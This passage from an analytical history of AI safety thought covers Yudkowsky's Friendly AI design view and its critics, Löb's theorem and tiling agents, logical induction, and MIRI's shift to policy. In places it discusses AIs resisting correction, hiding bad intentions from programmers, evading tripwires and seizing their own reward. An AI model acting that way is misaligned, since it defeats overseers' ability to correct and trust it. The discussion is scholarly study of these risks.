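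The evolutionary argument removes one reason for fear, but it doesn't make the machine safe. Yudkowsky himself gave the example of a traffic controller that might run over pedestrians because its only goal is to keep cars moving. A machine can also resist without any instinct, as his example of a machine with three supergoals showed. Designers can stop worrying about the dangers the argument rules out, but they still have to find a goal system that avoids the others.

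### Why he distrusted constraints

In 2001, much of the discussion about controlling AI consisted of one person proposing a carefully worded order and another finding a loophole in it. Yudkowsky traced the habit to old stories about djinns and contracts with the Devil, in which he saw two problems. A "diabolic" servant twists the order to suit its own wishes, while a "golemic" one does not understand the order, like the golems in Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay* that polish dishes until they are as thin as paper.

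Yudkowsky thought that designers who spoke of "controlling" an AI had misunderstood the job. He wanted the AI to generate good wishes itself, as people do. People who decide to cross a street do not worry that they will take the decision as an instruction to pave it over, because they formed the wish and know what they meant by it. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. A self-modifying AI is cleverer than its guards and can also redesign itself, so any restriction it has no use for is likely to disappear. He therefore wanted only features that the AI would put back if somebody deleted them.

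He did not object to safeguards themselves, and thought a Friendly AI should help build them, because a stray particle of radiation could flip a bit in its memory and lead it to produce a successor that the original AI would regard as unFriendly. He also did not claim to have proved that force would fail, but he called it "conservative", in the engineering sense, to assume that it would.

### Designing for ten times the traffic

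Suppose a company plans a toll bridge. A conservative estimate of its revenue assumes that half as many people will cross as expected. A conservative engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Both are being careful, but they make opposite assumptions because they fear opposite mistakes. Yudkowsky thought that futurists who wished to sound sober made the first kind of assumption about AI, when its designers needed the second. The main contrasts from his two lists are these:

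| Question | Assumption that makes design easier | Assumption to design for |
|---|---|---|
| How does the AI improve itself? | Slowly, with human help | Rapidly, by itself |
| How long does it take to surpass humans? | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| How much does its mind change on the way? | A little | Drastically |
| How much power does it have? | It must cooperate with people to survive | It has advanced nanotechnology and need not cooperate |
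| What if the first version goes wrong? | Somebody pulls the plug | Nobody can undo the damage |
| Can people see what it is thinking? | Yes | No, and it could probably hide bad intentions |
| Do its programmers understand the problem? | Completely | They make fundamental philosophical errors |

Just as a bridge that can carry tanks can also carry a minivan, an AI that stays Friendly when it can rearrange matter at will is likely to stay Friendly when it controls traffic lights, though the reverse may not hold. Yudkowsky also argued that the stakes differ, since a traffic controller could endanger a few million people and the more powerful machine could endanger billions. Multiplying lives by probability gives a 0.1 per cent chance of the second case as much weight as the certainty of the first. He used this as a rough guide to which cases designers should prepare for, but did not endorse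 the calculation itself.

He told designers to "oversolve" the problem, so that in hindsight they would see they had won by a wide margin. He argued that the future always holds one surprise nobody anticipated, so people who expect to win narrowly will probably lose. He compared a margin for error to leaving for the airport 30 minutes early. Leaving early takes an extra half hour each time, but arriving 30 minutes late means losing the ticket and whatever the journey was for.

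The design must also tolerate the programmers' own mistakes. Yudkowsky considered such mistakes nearly certain, so he thought that anyone who claimed Friendly AI was feasible first had to show that the architecture could recover from them. The more errors it can recover from, the less competent its programmers need to be. He also demanded zero unrecoverable errors in the first version, an early form of his later argument about the first critical try. The two demands are compatible because only some mistakes are unrecoverable. An AI can recover from many wrong moral judgments if it wants to learn the right ones, but if its programmers fail to give it that goal, it has no reason to let them correct anything.

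Yudkowsky admitted that designers can choose assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. He did not mention a weakness in the bridge comparison. A bridge built for the heaviest vehicle will carry all the others, but hazards from AI cannot be ranked on a single scale like weight. A design could withstand a takeoff lasting a few hours and still be useless in a world where rival companies sell many weaker machines for decades. His lists allow for several AIs with different goals and for programmers who make mistakes, but not for programmers whose employers want something other than Friendliness.

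### Two ways to fail

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky divided designers' mistakes into two kinds. In a *technical failure*, the AI runs its designers' code as written but does not do what they think it does. In a *philosophical failure*, the designers try to build the wrong thing, so even success would help no one.

Yudkowsky illustrated philosophical failure with a programmer who builds an AI to implement communism because he believes it will make people better off. If communism makes people worse off, the AI has no reason to change course, because its goal is to implement communism, not to make people better off. Yudkowsky said the same would be true of any other political system, since the programmer has specified a means but not the end it was meant to serve. A programmer who wants a chess program to play better than he does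 avoids this mistake, because he cannot supply the moves himself and has to program a search for winning ones.

Yudkowsky did not expect the mistake to tempt anyone who knew decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions by their expected results. He called the failure philosophical but blamed it on a lack of technical knowledge. That diagnosis fits a communist who values communism for its effects, but someone who thinks common ownership is right in itself has not confused a means with an end, and he will not learn from decision theory that his end is wrong.

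In *Friendly Advice?*, a commentary on a chapter in which Yudkowsky repeated the distinction, the philosopher Colin Allen (2012) compared it to telling investors to buy low and sell high, which he thought was sound advice that nobody could use. Allen also rejected Yudkowsky's view that engineers first select a design by rigorous theory and then build it. Real engineers, he wrote, start from inherited designs and refine them through repeated testing. Stephenson's bridge supports Allen here, but the design view concerns a machine whose first serious failure might leave no chance to refine it.

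Another critic doubted that a very intelligent machine could fail in this way. If a person proposed to make humanity happy by rewiring everyone's brain to enjoy sitting in a bottle of dopamine, most people would think him insane. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* asks what definition of intelligence would let a machine with the same plan count as superintelligent. The design view uses a narrow definition, in which a machine is intelligent if it is good at reaching its goals, whatever they are. If the definition also required good judgment about goals, designers would still have to make sure that their machine had that judgment, which is the original problem.

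### Who would own the machine

Bill Hibbard's main target was the gap in Yudkowsky's lists. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments. These owners would choose the machines' values, whatever their researchers preferred. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. The Institute's guidelines left terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" for the programmers to interpret, so a rich organisation could interpret them to suit itself. Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation, and an agency to monitor AI development.

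Yudkowsky answered within a day, in an email headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). He conceded that the terms lacked definitions and that his theory was "confessedly incomplete". He said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical objects, the information reaching the AI and computations it could perform. He conceded nothing on politics. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger is that somebody will do it by accident. He argued that a company that tried to build an AI devoted to its profits would lack the understanding to give an AI any chosen values, so people arguing over which values to install were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Anybody with that understanding could install fair values, and he found it hard to believe they would choose something "small and mean".

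Yudkowsky was right that nobody can misuse the ability to give a machine values until somebody has that ability. But the fact that skilled designers *could* install fair values is no evidence that they, or the people who pay them, would. He also treated the skill as all or nothing. A company may be able to control a machine well enough to sell it, but not well enough to trust it with great power. The conflict of interest Hibbard warned of and the accident Yudkowsky warned of could then happen together. Hibbard's forecast of who would own the machines has held up well, since large companies with enormous computers build the most capable systems today.

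Yudkowsky conceded that he might dismiss the matter as ordinary politics if AI could not rapidly improve itself and officials could understand what they were regulating. He expected neither condition to hold. Much of his disagreement with Hibbard was therefore about how fast an AI would become powerful, as was his disagreement with another critic, Ben Goertzel.

### Speed and the order of work

Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it appeared, and he later held the title of director of research at the Institute. The Institute helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a machine with broad abilities like a human's. By 2010 people influenced by the Institute were writing that they hoped OpenCog would fail, because they thought it would otherwise kill everybody. Goertzel called this claim the "Scary Idea". In *The Singularity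 Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he said he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he put one together from what its supporters had told him.

His reconstruction has four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine whose values are roughly human may soon drift away from them.
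3. An AGI will probably improve itself very quickly once it reaches a certain level.
4. Such a "hard takeoff" will probably end in disaster unless the machine began with a provably Friendly design.

Goertzel found the first premise plausible but was not convinced. He rejected the second because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong view on how likely the fourth premise was. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, because nobody can define "Friendliness" precisely enough and any powerful system running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable.

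The first premise gives the argument little support by itself, because nobody builds an AI by picking minds at random. Goertzel's answer to the second premise is weaker than it looks. Human values have changed greatly, but people made those changes themselves and could argue about them. That history is poor evidence about a powerful machine that holds most human values but lacks one.

Goertzel's best point was that showing a frightening thing to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. An engineer can design for fifteen-ton trucks without believing that they are coming, but someone who accuses Goertzel of planning mass murder has to believe that the disaster is coming. Yudkowsky had treated the fast takeoff both as the conservative assumption and as the scenario he thought most likely. An assumption made for safety's sake does harm when it is used to limit what people may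 build, and Goertzel counted that harm in deaths from diseases that an AGI might have cured.

Other critics accepted the danger but doubted that Friendliness could be solved in time. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss something important. He also thought the work would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a small group attempting a harder problem with fewer methods would be unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could add Friendliness as a separate part: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, added that nobody gains by being the first to build a machine they have no reason to trust. These replies explain why the Institute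 should not hurry, but they don't address Legg's worry that someone else would build AGI first.

In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Fox and Sotala (2013) illustrate this worry with hypothetical numbers. Suppose the Institute has a 10 per cent chance of achieving complete safety, while researchers have a 40 per cent chance of finding a rough method that offers 40 per cent safety. The first plan would then succeed 10 per cent of the time and the second 16 per cent. Fox and Sotala recommended pursuing both, because turning even a perfect theory into a program would introduce compromises and errors.

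Yudkowsky answered in the comments that people arrive at figures like 40 per cent only when they don't look closely. Suppose an AI modifies itself a billion times, and each modification has a small, independent probability *p* of warping its goals. The chance that the goals survive is (1 − *p*)^1,000,000,000. If *p* is one in a billion, that chance is about 37 per cent. If *p* is one in a hundred million, it falls to about one in 22,000. A 99 per cent chance requires a *p* of roughly one in a hundred billion, and no realistic amount of testing could confirm a number that small. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a method that removed the independent risk from each step, which is one reason the Institute turned to formal proof.

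The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the billion unsupervised changes. If people build each version, fifty versions with a 1 per cent risk apiece leave about a 60 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong. That is a terrible safety record, but disaster is far from certain, and people who notice a fault can go back to an earlier version. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky accepted that tripwires might catch an AI when it first began to look for ways to deceive its programmers. He valued them because they could persuade people to abandon a bad design in time. He thought it would be suicidal to patch the fault and carry on.

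In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky questioned whether the machine needed goals. He was assessing the Institute's case for its work, and objected that it had neglected the difference between agents and tools. An agent works out the best action and carries it out, while a tool only shows its result to a person, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. If people can get what they need from tools, they may never have to trust a machine's goals.

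A driver can judge a route because he knows roads and can turn back. Someone who asks a machine for a plan to reorganise an economy is less able to judge the answer, since he asked because he couldn't work out the consequences himself. Yudkowsky's chess programmer similarly can't predict the moves of a program that plays better than he does. The tool must also choose which consequences to show, and to choose well it needs some account of what its user cares about. Tools would still be safer than agents in one respect, because a person has to approve each action. But people can give up that protection whenever they find it inconvenient, and developers have since connected language models to software that lets the models act on their own plans.

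### Machines trained on human text

In his 2003 email, Yudkowsky warned that people with enough computing power might produce intelligence by brute force without understanding it, but that nobody could produce Friendliness that way. The first half of the warning describes current practice fairly well. Developers choose the structure of a network, train it to predict a huge amount of text, most of it written by people, and then adjust it with further examples and rewards. Nobody writes the network's goal system, and its motives, if it has any, depend on billions of numbers that training sets.

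The premise that motives come from design now holds only in a weak form. What a model pursues still depends on what its developers did, but they cannot tell from their plans what that will be. In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped to give an AI a hypothesis about Friendliness and a wish to improve that hypothesis. Developers have no reliable way to put either into a network. They can reward the behaviour they would expect from a machine that had both, but a machine with some other goal might earn the same rewards, as with Hibbard's smiles.

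The premise about human traits has held up less well. Yudkowsky had good reason to think resentment would not arise in a blank machine, but human writing is full of revenge and self-justification, and a model that predicts such writing well has learned to produce both. He noted this possibility in a 2001 footnote, where he wrote that a fairly stupid AI might pick up the idea of punching back from human literature, though it might equally well strangle its attacker, or burst into tears and accuse him of not loving it. Elsewhere he guaranteed that an AI bent on exterminating humanity would never make a speech about humans having had their time, but a model trained on enough science fiction can write that speech on request.

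He also thought that nobody could reproduce human self-deception by accident, because this would require a society of competing minds that lied to one another and whose faces revealed their lies. Training on text copies the habits of people whose ancestors lived through that history, without repeating the history itself. His warning against mistaking a machine for a human has therefore become more useful. A resentful paragraph is weak evidence of a resentful machine when the model could have written it with or without resentment, so observers have to look at what the machine does.

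Training on human text has made it easier to build machines that understand instructions. Yudkowsky listed the idea that every AI, however primitive, understands ordinary language as a film cliché. Fairly modest models now understand it well enough that a golem misreading "polish the dishes" is much less of a worry. But a machine can understand perfectly well what people want and still pursue something else, so the problem he called structure remains.

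Training does not affect the premise about constraints, because that premise concerns what a superintelligence could do, not how it was made. The premise has always applied less strongly to weaker machines, and Goertzel was right that people would have years to study those. But if constraints eventually fail, safety will have to come from the machine's goals, which developers cannot yet design in the sense Yudkowsky intended.

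His method of conservative assumptions has aged better because it does not depend on how an AI is made. He listed neural networks that cannot inspect themselves as an easier assumption and thinking that people cannot observe as a harder one. The first is easier because a machine that cannot rewrite its own goals would struggle to resist programmers who change them. Large networks now have both properties to a considerable degree, but they may lose the helpful one, their inability to inspect and rewrite themselves, first. A model that becomes good enough at AI research could help redesign its successors while its developers still cannot tell what it is trying to achieve.

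## How the design view turned into mathematics

In 2001 Yudkowsky did not expect mathematical proof to matter much to AI. The glossary of his *Creating Friendly AI* includes a "Law of Pragmatism": any thinking that people can formalise mathematically, or implement in a provably correct way, is "too simple to contribute materially to intelligence". By 2013 he and his colleagues were writing papers in mathematical logic about how one machine could prove that another was safe to switch on. They still held the design view, but now thought a designer had to know far more before building anything.

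### From pragmatism to proof

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 plans for AI and saw what they would have done. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed, and had even claimed to allow for the risk of a fundamental mistake. He compared such arguments to clever reasons for stepping on ground that may hide a landmine, which sound much less clever once you have seen the spot explode. His new rule was not to proceed until he positively knew that the ground was safe.

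The rule left Yudkowsky without a recognised job. He said people in the field understood someone who claimed to know how to build an AGI, and someone who worked on narrower programs because he didn't know how. They had no category for someone who intended to build one but admitted that he first needed to learn something he didn't yet know, and was trying to learn it. One reader compared him to a man who prepares to write the Great American Novel by thinking about it all his life. Another replied that this sounds much better when you remember that a bad novel could destroy the world.

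Yudkowsky did not mention proofs in the essay, but a reader argued in the comments that a robust solution would have to be a program tied firmly to a proof, since a single arithmetic overflow could raise the value a machine places on cheesecake from 10^-3 to 10^50. Yudkowsky had already written about deduction in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which lists several ways to wipe out humanity. One is to build a machine that improves itself by deduction, keeps its target with a probability of nearly 100 per cent, and has a target its programmers misunderstood.

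That danger comes from his division of Friendly AI into three subproblems:

1. Keep an "abstract invariant" fixed while the machine rewrites its own goal system. An invariant is whatever stays the same through a change, and here it is the target that the machine steers towards.
2. Choose something nice to do with the AI, which was the question CEV was supposed to answer.
3. Design a framework for the invariant that does not automatically wipe out the human species.

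Yudkowsky described the first as "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", placed the second midway, and called the third "the hard part". The first can be solved without solving the third. Suppose people press a reward button when a machine pleases them, and the machine's invariant is to maximise the total reward. It could keep that target perfectly through every change to its code and still fill the solar system with ever-larger numbers recording its score.

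By 2013 the first and easiest of the three subproblems had become the centre of the Institute's technical work. It was harder than Yudkowsky had thought, but researchers could state it precisely enough for their claims about it to be shown wrong. In a discussion of that work, Yudkowsky wrote that crisp difficulties are rare and valuable, and that people learn more by checking whether a proof goes through than by relying on verbal argument. This is a good reason to start with the first subproblem, but it doesn't make the third any easier, and a group that picks its problems this way may spend years on the part that happens to suit its tools.

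### Löb's obstacle

The first subproblem is harder than the three-supergoals argument of 2001 makes it look. A machine judges the future by its present goals, so it will try to keep them, but it also has to work out which of its possible successors would keep those goals.

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory T, which contains the axioms of arithmetic and a description of the agent's world. The agent takes an action *b* only if it can prove in T that *b* will achieve its goal. It must now decide whether to switch on a successor that thinks faster but uses the same theory, goal and rule.

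The agent can't predict every action its successor will take, and if it could, it would have little need for the successor. It knows just that the successor will take an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves the goal. To approve the successor, the agent must therefore be able to infer "*b* achieves the goal" from "there is a proof in T that *b* achieves the goal", for any action *b*.

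Logicians write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in T". The agent needs to prove, inside T, that □φ → φ for every φ of the relevant kind. Anyone who trusts T already believes this. In 1955, however, the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove □φ → φ only if T can prove φ outright. His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.
2. Using a technique of Kurt Gödel's, construct a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to □ψ → φ.
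3. Suppose there were a proof of ψ in T. Proofs can be checked mechanically, so T would also prove □ψ. By step 2, T would then prove φ. T is strong enough to follow this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
4. Steps 1 and 3 together give a proof in T of □ψ → φ.
5. By step 2, that is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
6. Since T proves ψ, T also proves □ψ, and step 4 then gives φ.

A theory that proved □φ → φ for every φ would prove that 0 = 1, and so would be worthless. (Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency is the case where φ is "0 = 1".) The agent can therefore approve its successor's actions only if it has already proved for itself that they achieve the goal. It has to reject an exact copy of itself, and for the same reason it has no general grounds for trusting its own future conclusions.

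Löb's theorem blocks one way of building trust but does not show that every way must fail. One reader objected that humans are intelligent, yet the problem hardly affects them because they do not rewrite themselves much. Another replied that nobody had claimed you must solve the problem to build an AGI, only to build a Friendly AI that modifies itself.

### Tiling agents

Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff named the difficulty "the Löbian obstacle" in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a paper they released in draft in 2013 after two workshops with other mathematicians. Agents "tile" if each approves building another agent very similar to itself, including in its goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

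One way around the obstacle uses a numbered series of theories. The lowest is ordinary arithmetic, and each higher theory adds the axiom that whatever the theory below it proves is true. An agent that uses theory 100 can then approve a successor that uses theory 99, which can approve one that uses theory 98. This contradicts no theorem, because no agent has to trust its own theory. But every successor reasons in a weaker theory than its parent, and an agent that uses the lowest theory can't approve any successor. An AI that is supposed to improve itself should not have to give up some of its mathematics each time it creates a successor.

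Another method leaves the rung unspecified. All the agents use one theory containing an unspecified whole number K, and when an agent learns that the theory proves something about K, it may conclude the same thing about K − 1. Trust drops by one step at each handover, but because K has no fixed value, parent and child can follow the same rule. For any finite chain of successors, some K is large enough to make the reasoning sound. The method works, but it's hard to believe that a sensible machine's confidence in itself would depend on an unspecified number.

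Unlimited self-trust would also cause trouble. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and any day will do. Today it reasons that its successor will make sure somebody presses the button, so it can safely leave the job. Tomorrow its successor reasons the same way, and so does every one after it. Each agent has approved a successor with the right goal, but nobody ever presses the button. Researchers at the Institute called this the procrastination paradox. A satisfactory theory must therefore allow a machine to trust its successors without letting it leave every task to them.

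Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their results to deterministic worlds that the agent only partly knows and, very crudely, to worlds with probabilities, but they left the general probabilistic problem open. Their agents have a suggester, which proposes actions, and a verifier, which accepts an action only when given a proof. This division is safe in logic because a valid proof stays valid whatever else anyone learns. But a probability can change with new evidence, so a suggester could get bad plans accepted by choosing which evidence to present. For example, a plan may look 99 per cent safe on the evidence the verifier has seen and 20 per cent safe once it sees the rest.

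The paper also describes, but doesn't solve, a problem caused by limited computing power. A real machine can't search for the best possible successor, but if it accepts any successor that is good enough, it may accept a far worse one than it could have built. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed that a machine should replace its code whenever it can prove the replacement is better, but Yudkowsky considered that criterion underspecified.

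The paper was a long way from any machine anyone might build, as Yudkowsky readily acknowledged. He wanted proof, not to feel absolutely safe, but to keep a small independent risk in each self-modification from accumulating, which was the problem behind his arithmetic about a billion changes. He pointed out that at least the early modifications would happen inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable, and that proofs carry no separate risk at each step if their axioms are true. Testing a new version on sample problems measures its average performance, which is the wrong measure when one failure could be catastrophic.

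The condition about axioms matters a great deal because a single mistake in them, or in the formal description of the goal, would affect every later version of the machine. A proof can keep the goal fixed through a billion changes, but if the goal is wrong, every version will pursue the wrong thing. Fox and Sotala had also noted that a proof of Friendliness might itself be wrong, and that Yudkowsky's own view that people should treat even mathematical claims as uncertain applies to it.

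Yudkowsky defended the unrealistic setting by comparing it to chess. Describing a program that would play perfectly with infinite computing power is still very far from building Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion. But he argued that anyone who can't describe such a program is confused about chess and has no hope of building a real chess computer. He admitted that nobody could be sure the comparison held for self-modifying AI.

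One reader objected that a self-improving system can be modeled in many ways, including as the Chinese economy or as a chess program that adjusts how it values positions. The reader asked why a machine that reasons in formal logic should be more relevant than any of 10^10 other models. Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome a paper showing how one economy could build another while deriving all its prices from a constant set of basic values. He also cited AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It had been useful because critics could say precisely what was wrong with it, for instance that such an agent might seize control of its own reward. He said that if someone found five key properties that tiling agents lacked, the paper would have been fully worth the effort.

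That is a fair standard for a first paper, and the draft met part of it by exposing the problem with probabilities. It doesn't answer the reader's other point, that money and talent spent on one model could go to something else. Whether work on an ideal agent helps with real machines depends on how much the two have in common, and proving more theorems about the ideal agent can't establish that.

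### Philosophy, then mathematics, then engineering

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, gave the wider rationale in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013). His example was causation. For centuries philosophers wondered how anyone could learn what causes what, and some thought it impossible without experiments. Others kept making ideas such as probability and correlation more precise. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that people can sometimes infer causes from observations alone, and engineers then wrote software that does it in seconds. On this view, stable self-modification was still a philosophical problem, and MIRI's job was to turn it into a mathematical one.

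Muehlhauser also claimed that the writer Douglas Hofstadter's idea of "superrationality" had gone most of the way along this path. The idea concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, because each can expect the other to reach the same decision.

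The mathematical version replaces the players with programs that can read each other's code. A program could cooperate whenever the other's code is identical to its own, but then a trivial difference would prevent cooperation. Participants in MIRI's workshops proposed a better rule, in which each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Let φ be "both programs cooperate". If there is a proof of φ, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. This establishes □φ → φ, and φ then follows by Löb's theorem, the same theorem that stops an agent from approving its own copy. So the programs cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways.

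The result is progress because it turned part of a vague philosophical idea into a theorem. Researchers later extended it to programs with limited memory and time. But Hofstadter was writing about people, who cannot read each other's code and must guess whether the other player thinks as they do. The proof leaves out that guess, which was the most doubtful part of his argument. Muehlhauser wrote only that the idea "seems" to have become mathematics, because people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without losing something than at turning mathematics into engineering. He was similarly careful about the Institute's own tiling paper, which he described as formalising a toy version of one piece of the self-modification problem.

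His sequence describes some successes well, but he chose them because they succeeded, and it took centuries to get from the philosophers to Pearl. The sequence also conflicts with Vincenti's observation that working devices usually come before the theory that explains them. Yudkowsky would reply that it is too dangerous to learn about superintelligence the way engineers learned about steam engines. That is a reason to want the theory first, but it doesn't ensure that the theory will come first.

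### Logical induction

The agents in the tiling paper have another weakness. They can be certain of a mathematical statement, but they have no good way to be 70 per cent sure of it. MIRI's most substantial mathematical result deals with this problem. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, explains why ordinary probability theory doesn't help. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in the logician's sense of "implies", any statement implies every true one. Probability theory requires people to be at least as confident of a conclusion as of whatever implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. I. J. Good, who later predicted the intelligence explosion, had noticed the problem by 1950.

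Researchers had not agreed on what would count as solving the problem, but they had drawn up lists of properties a good reasoner should have. For example, its confidence should match how often it is right, and it should not become certain of anything without proof. Garrabrant and colleagues found a single condition that implies many of these properties.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who thinks the statement 50 per cent likely will buy or sell a share for 50 cents. Each trader in this market follows a strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount.

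Suppose the reasoner keeps offering 30 cents for shares in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7", for one large *n* after another. A trader sells it a share each day. The digits behave as if they were random, so the trader pays out $1 about one time in ten, or 10 cents a day on average, and makes 20 cents a day forever. No trader can profit like this from a logical inductor, so its price must settle near 10 cents, long before it has computed those digits. In the same way, a reasoner that was certain both that a program outputs 0 and that it outputs 1 would pay $2 for a pair of shares that can pay out at most $1. Traders would keep selling it such pairs until it learned that the two statements exclude each other.

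The paper includes an algorithm that meets the condition. Roughly, it simulates more and more traders, limits what each can lose, and combines their strategies into a single trader. Each day it looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing.

Logical induction also weakens Löb's obstacle. An agent that acts on proof has to prove that its theory is reliable, which it can't do. An inductor needs only to become confident that its theory is reliable, which Löb's theorem does not forbid. Inductors learn to expect that arithmetic will produce no contradiction in proofs up to enormous lengths, and they learn to trust their own later beliefs more than their present ones. If an inductor assumes that next year it will give some conjecture a probability above 90%, then in the long run the probability it gives today, on that assumption, will be about 90% or more. *A Formal Approach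 to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, lists this "strong trust in their own reasoning process" among the main results.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, and its good properties appear only in the long run, with poor guarantees of how long that will be. It also doesn't make decisions or choose what to think about. Its self-trust therefore covers only beliefs about whether statements are true, while a machine considering a successor also has to judge what the successor will do. The machine with the reward button could use an inductor's beliefs as well as a Friendly one could, so the work made no progress on the hardest subproblem of 2004.

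Work on tiling itself has moved slowly. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would tile. Twelve years after the first paper posed the question, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome. It uses versions of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent settles in advance how it would act in every situation instead of deciding afresh as it learns more, and sets out conditions under which agents keep their properties over time.

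### From theorems to a campaign for a halt

MIRI turned from studying strategy to technical research at the beginning of 2013. That October, in a conversation about MIRI's plans that Open Philanthropy later published, one participant explained the change and predicted that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower programs. He thought such a machine would have a very different architecture from one built for safety from the ground up. The Institute was therefore working on the kind of machine it thought people ought to build, although it expected AI developers to build something other than agents that reason by proof.

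The 2014 technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, divided the work into three problems: how to build agents that reliably pursue the goals people give them, how to make agents tolerate their designers' mistakes, and how to specify the right goals. Most of the detail concerned the first problem, including trust in successors, reasoning about uncertain mathematics, and decision theory. This work became known as *agent foundations*. When Soares took over as executive director in June 2015, he described MIRI's focus as the technical problems of long-term AI safety. A second agenda, in 2016, covered systems that resembled the machine learning of the day.

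In a November 2018 update, Soares named the general aim "deconfusion", meaning that people can think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Under that aim, a theorem about an impractical agent can count as a success if it clarifies what the question was. Soares also described newer MIRI research that, as an alternative to training large networks, looked for foundations for AI that people could understand and align from the start. He announced that MIRI would keep most new results private by default, partly because they might help others build dangerous machines sooner.

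In December 2020 MIRI reported that that research had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. Because the work was private, outsiders could not tell whether the ideas were wrong or a small team had run out of time on good ones. Outside reviewers could at least read the earlier mathematics, though they disagreed about its value.

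In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced new priorities, with policy first, public communication second and research third. Its leaders thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time, so they wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards machines smarter than humans. Later that year the agent-foundations researchers left to continue their work independently. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a general audience.

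This is less of a break with the design view than it appears. In 2002 Yudkowsky decided to build nothing until he knew it was safe to do so, and MIRI now asks everyone else to accept the same rule. The mathematics is not evidence that the rule is right. A group's failure to find a theory shows only that the theory is hard for that group to find, and people who expect to make machines safe by testing and correcting them never thought they needed such a theory.

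The question behind the tiling paper still matters, although the programme has ended. Large networks don't act on proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't limit them directly. But a developer who lets a network continue learning after release has to ask whether it will keep the properties that earlier tests found. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a June 2026 post about such systems, links to the 2013 announcement of the tiling paper.

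## The case that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering

Airlines, hospitals and nuclear power stations use dangerous machines, and their engineers have learned over decades how to keep accidents rare. People who hold the safety engineering view want AI developers to use the same methods. They agree with the design view that developers must plan for safety before they build the machine. But Yudkowsky looked for safety in the machine's goals, while a safety engineer looks at the whole arrangement in which people use it, including the operators, the alarms, the off switch and the managers who set the deadlines. Depending on that arrangement, a model with unreliable goals may be acceptable and a well-meaning one may be dangerous.

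### Engineering instead of machine ethics

In the early 2010s the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a field called "AI safety engineering". He was arguing against machine ethics, whose researchers try to give machines moral rules or judgment. Yampolskiy wanted machines to be safe rather than moral, and challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they would stay safe even while improving themselves.

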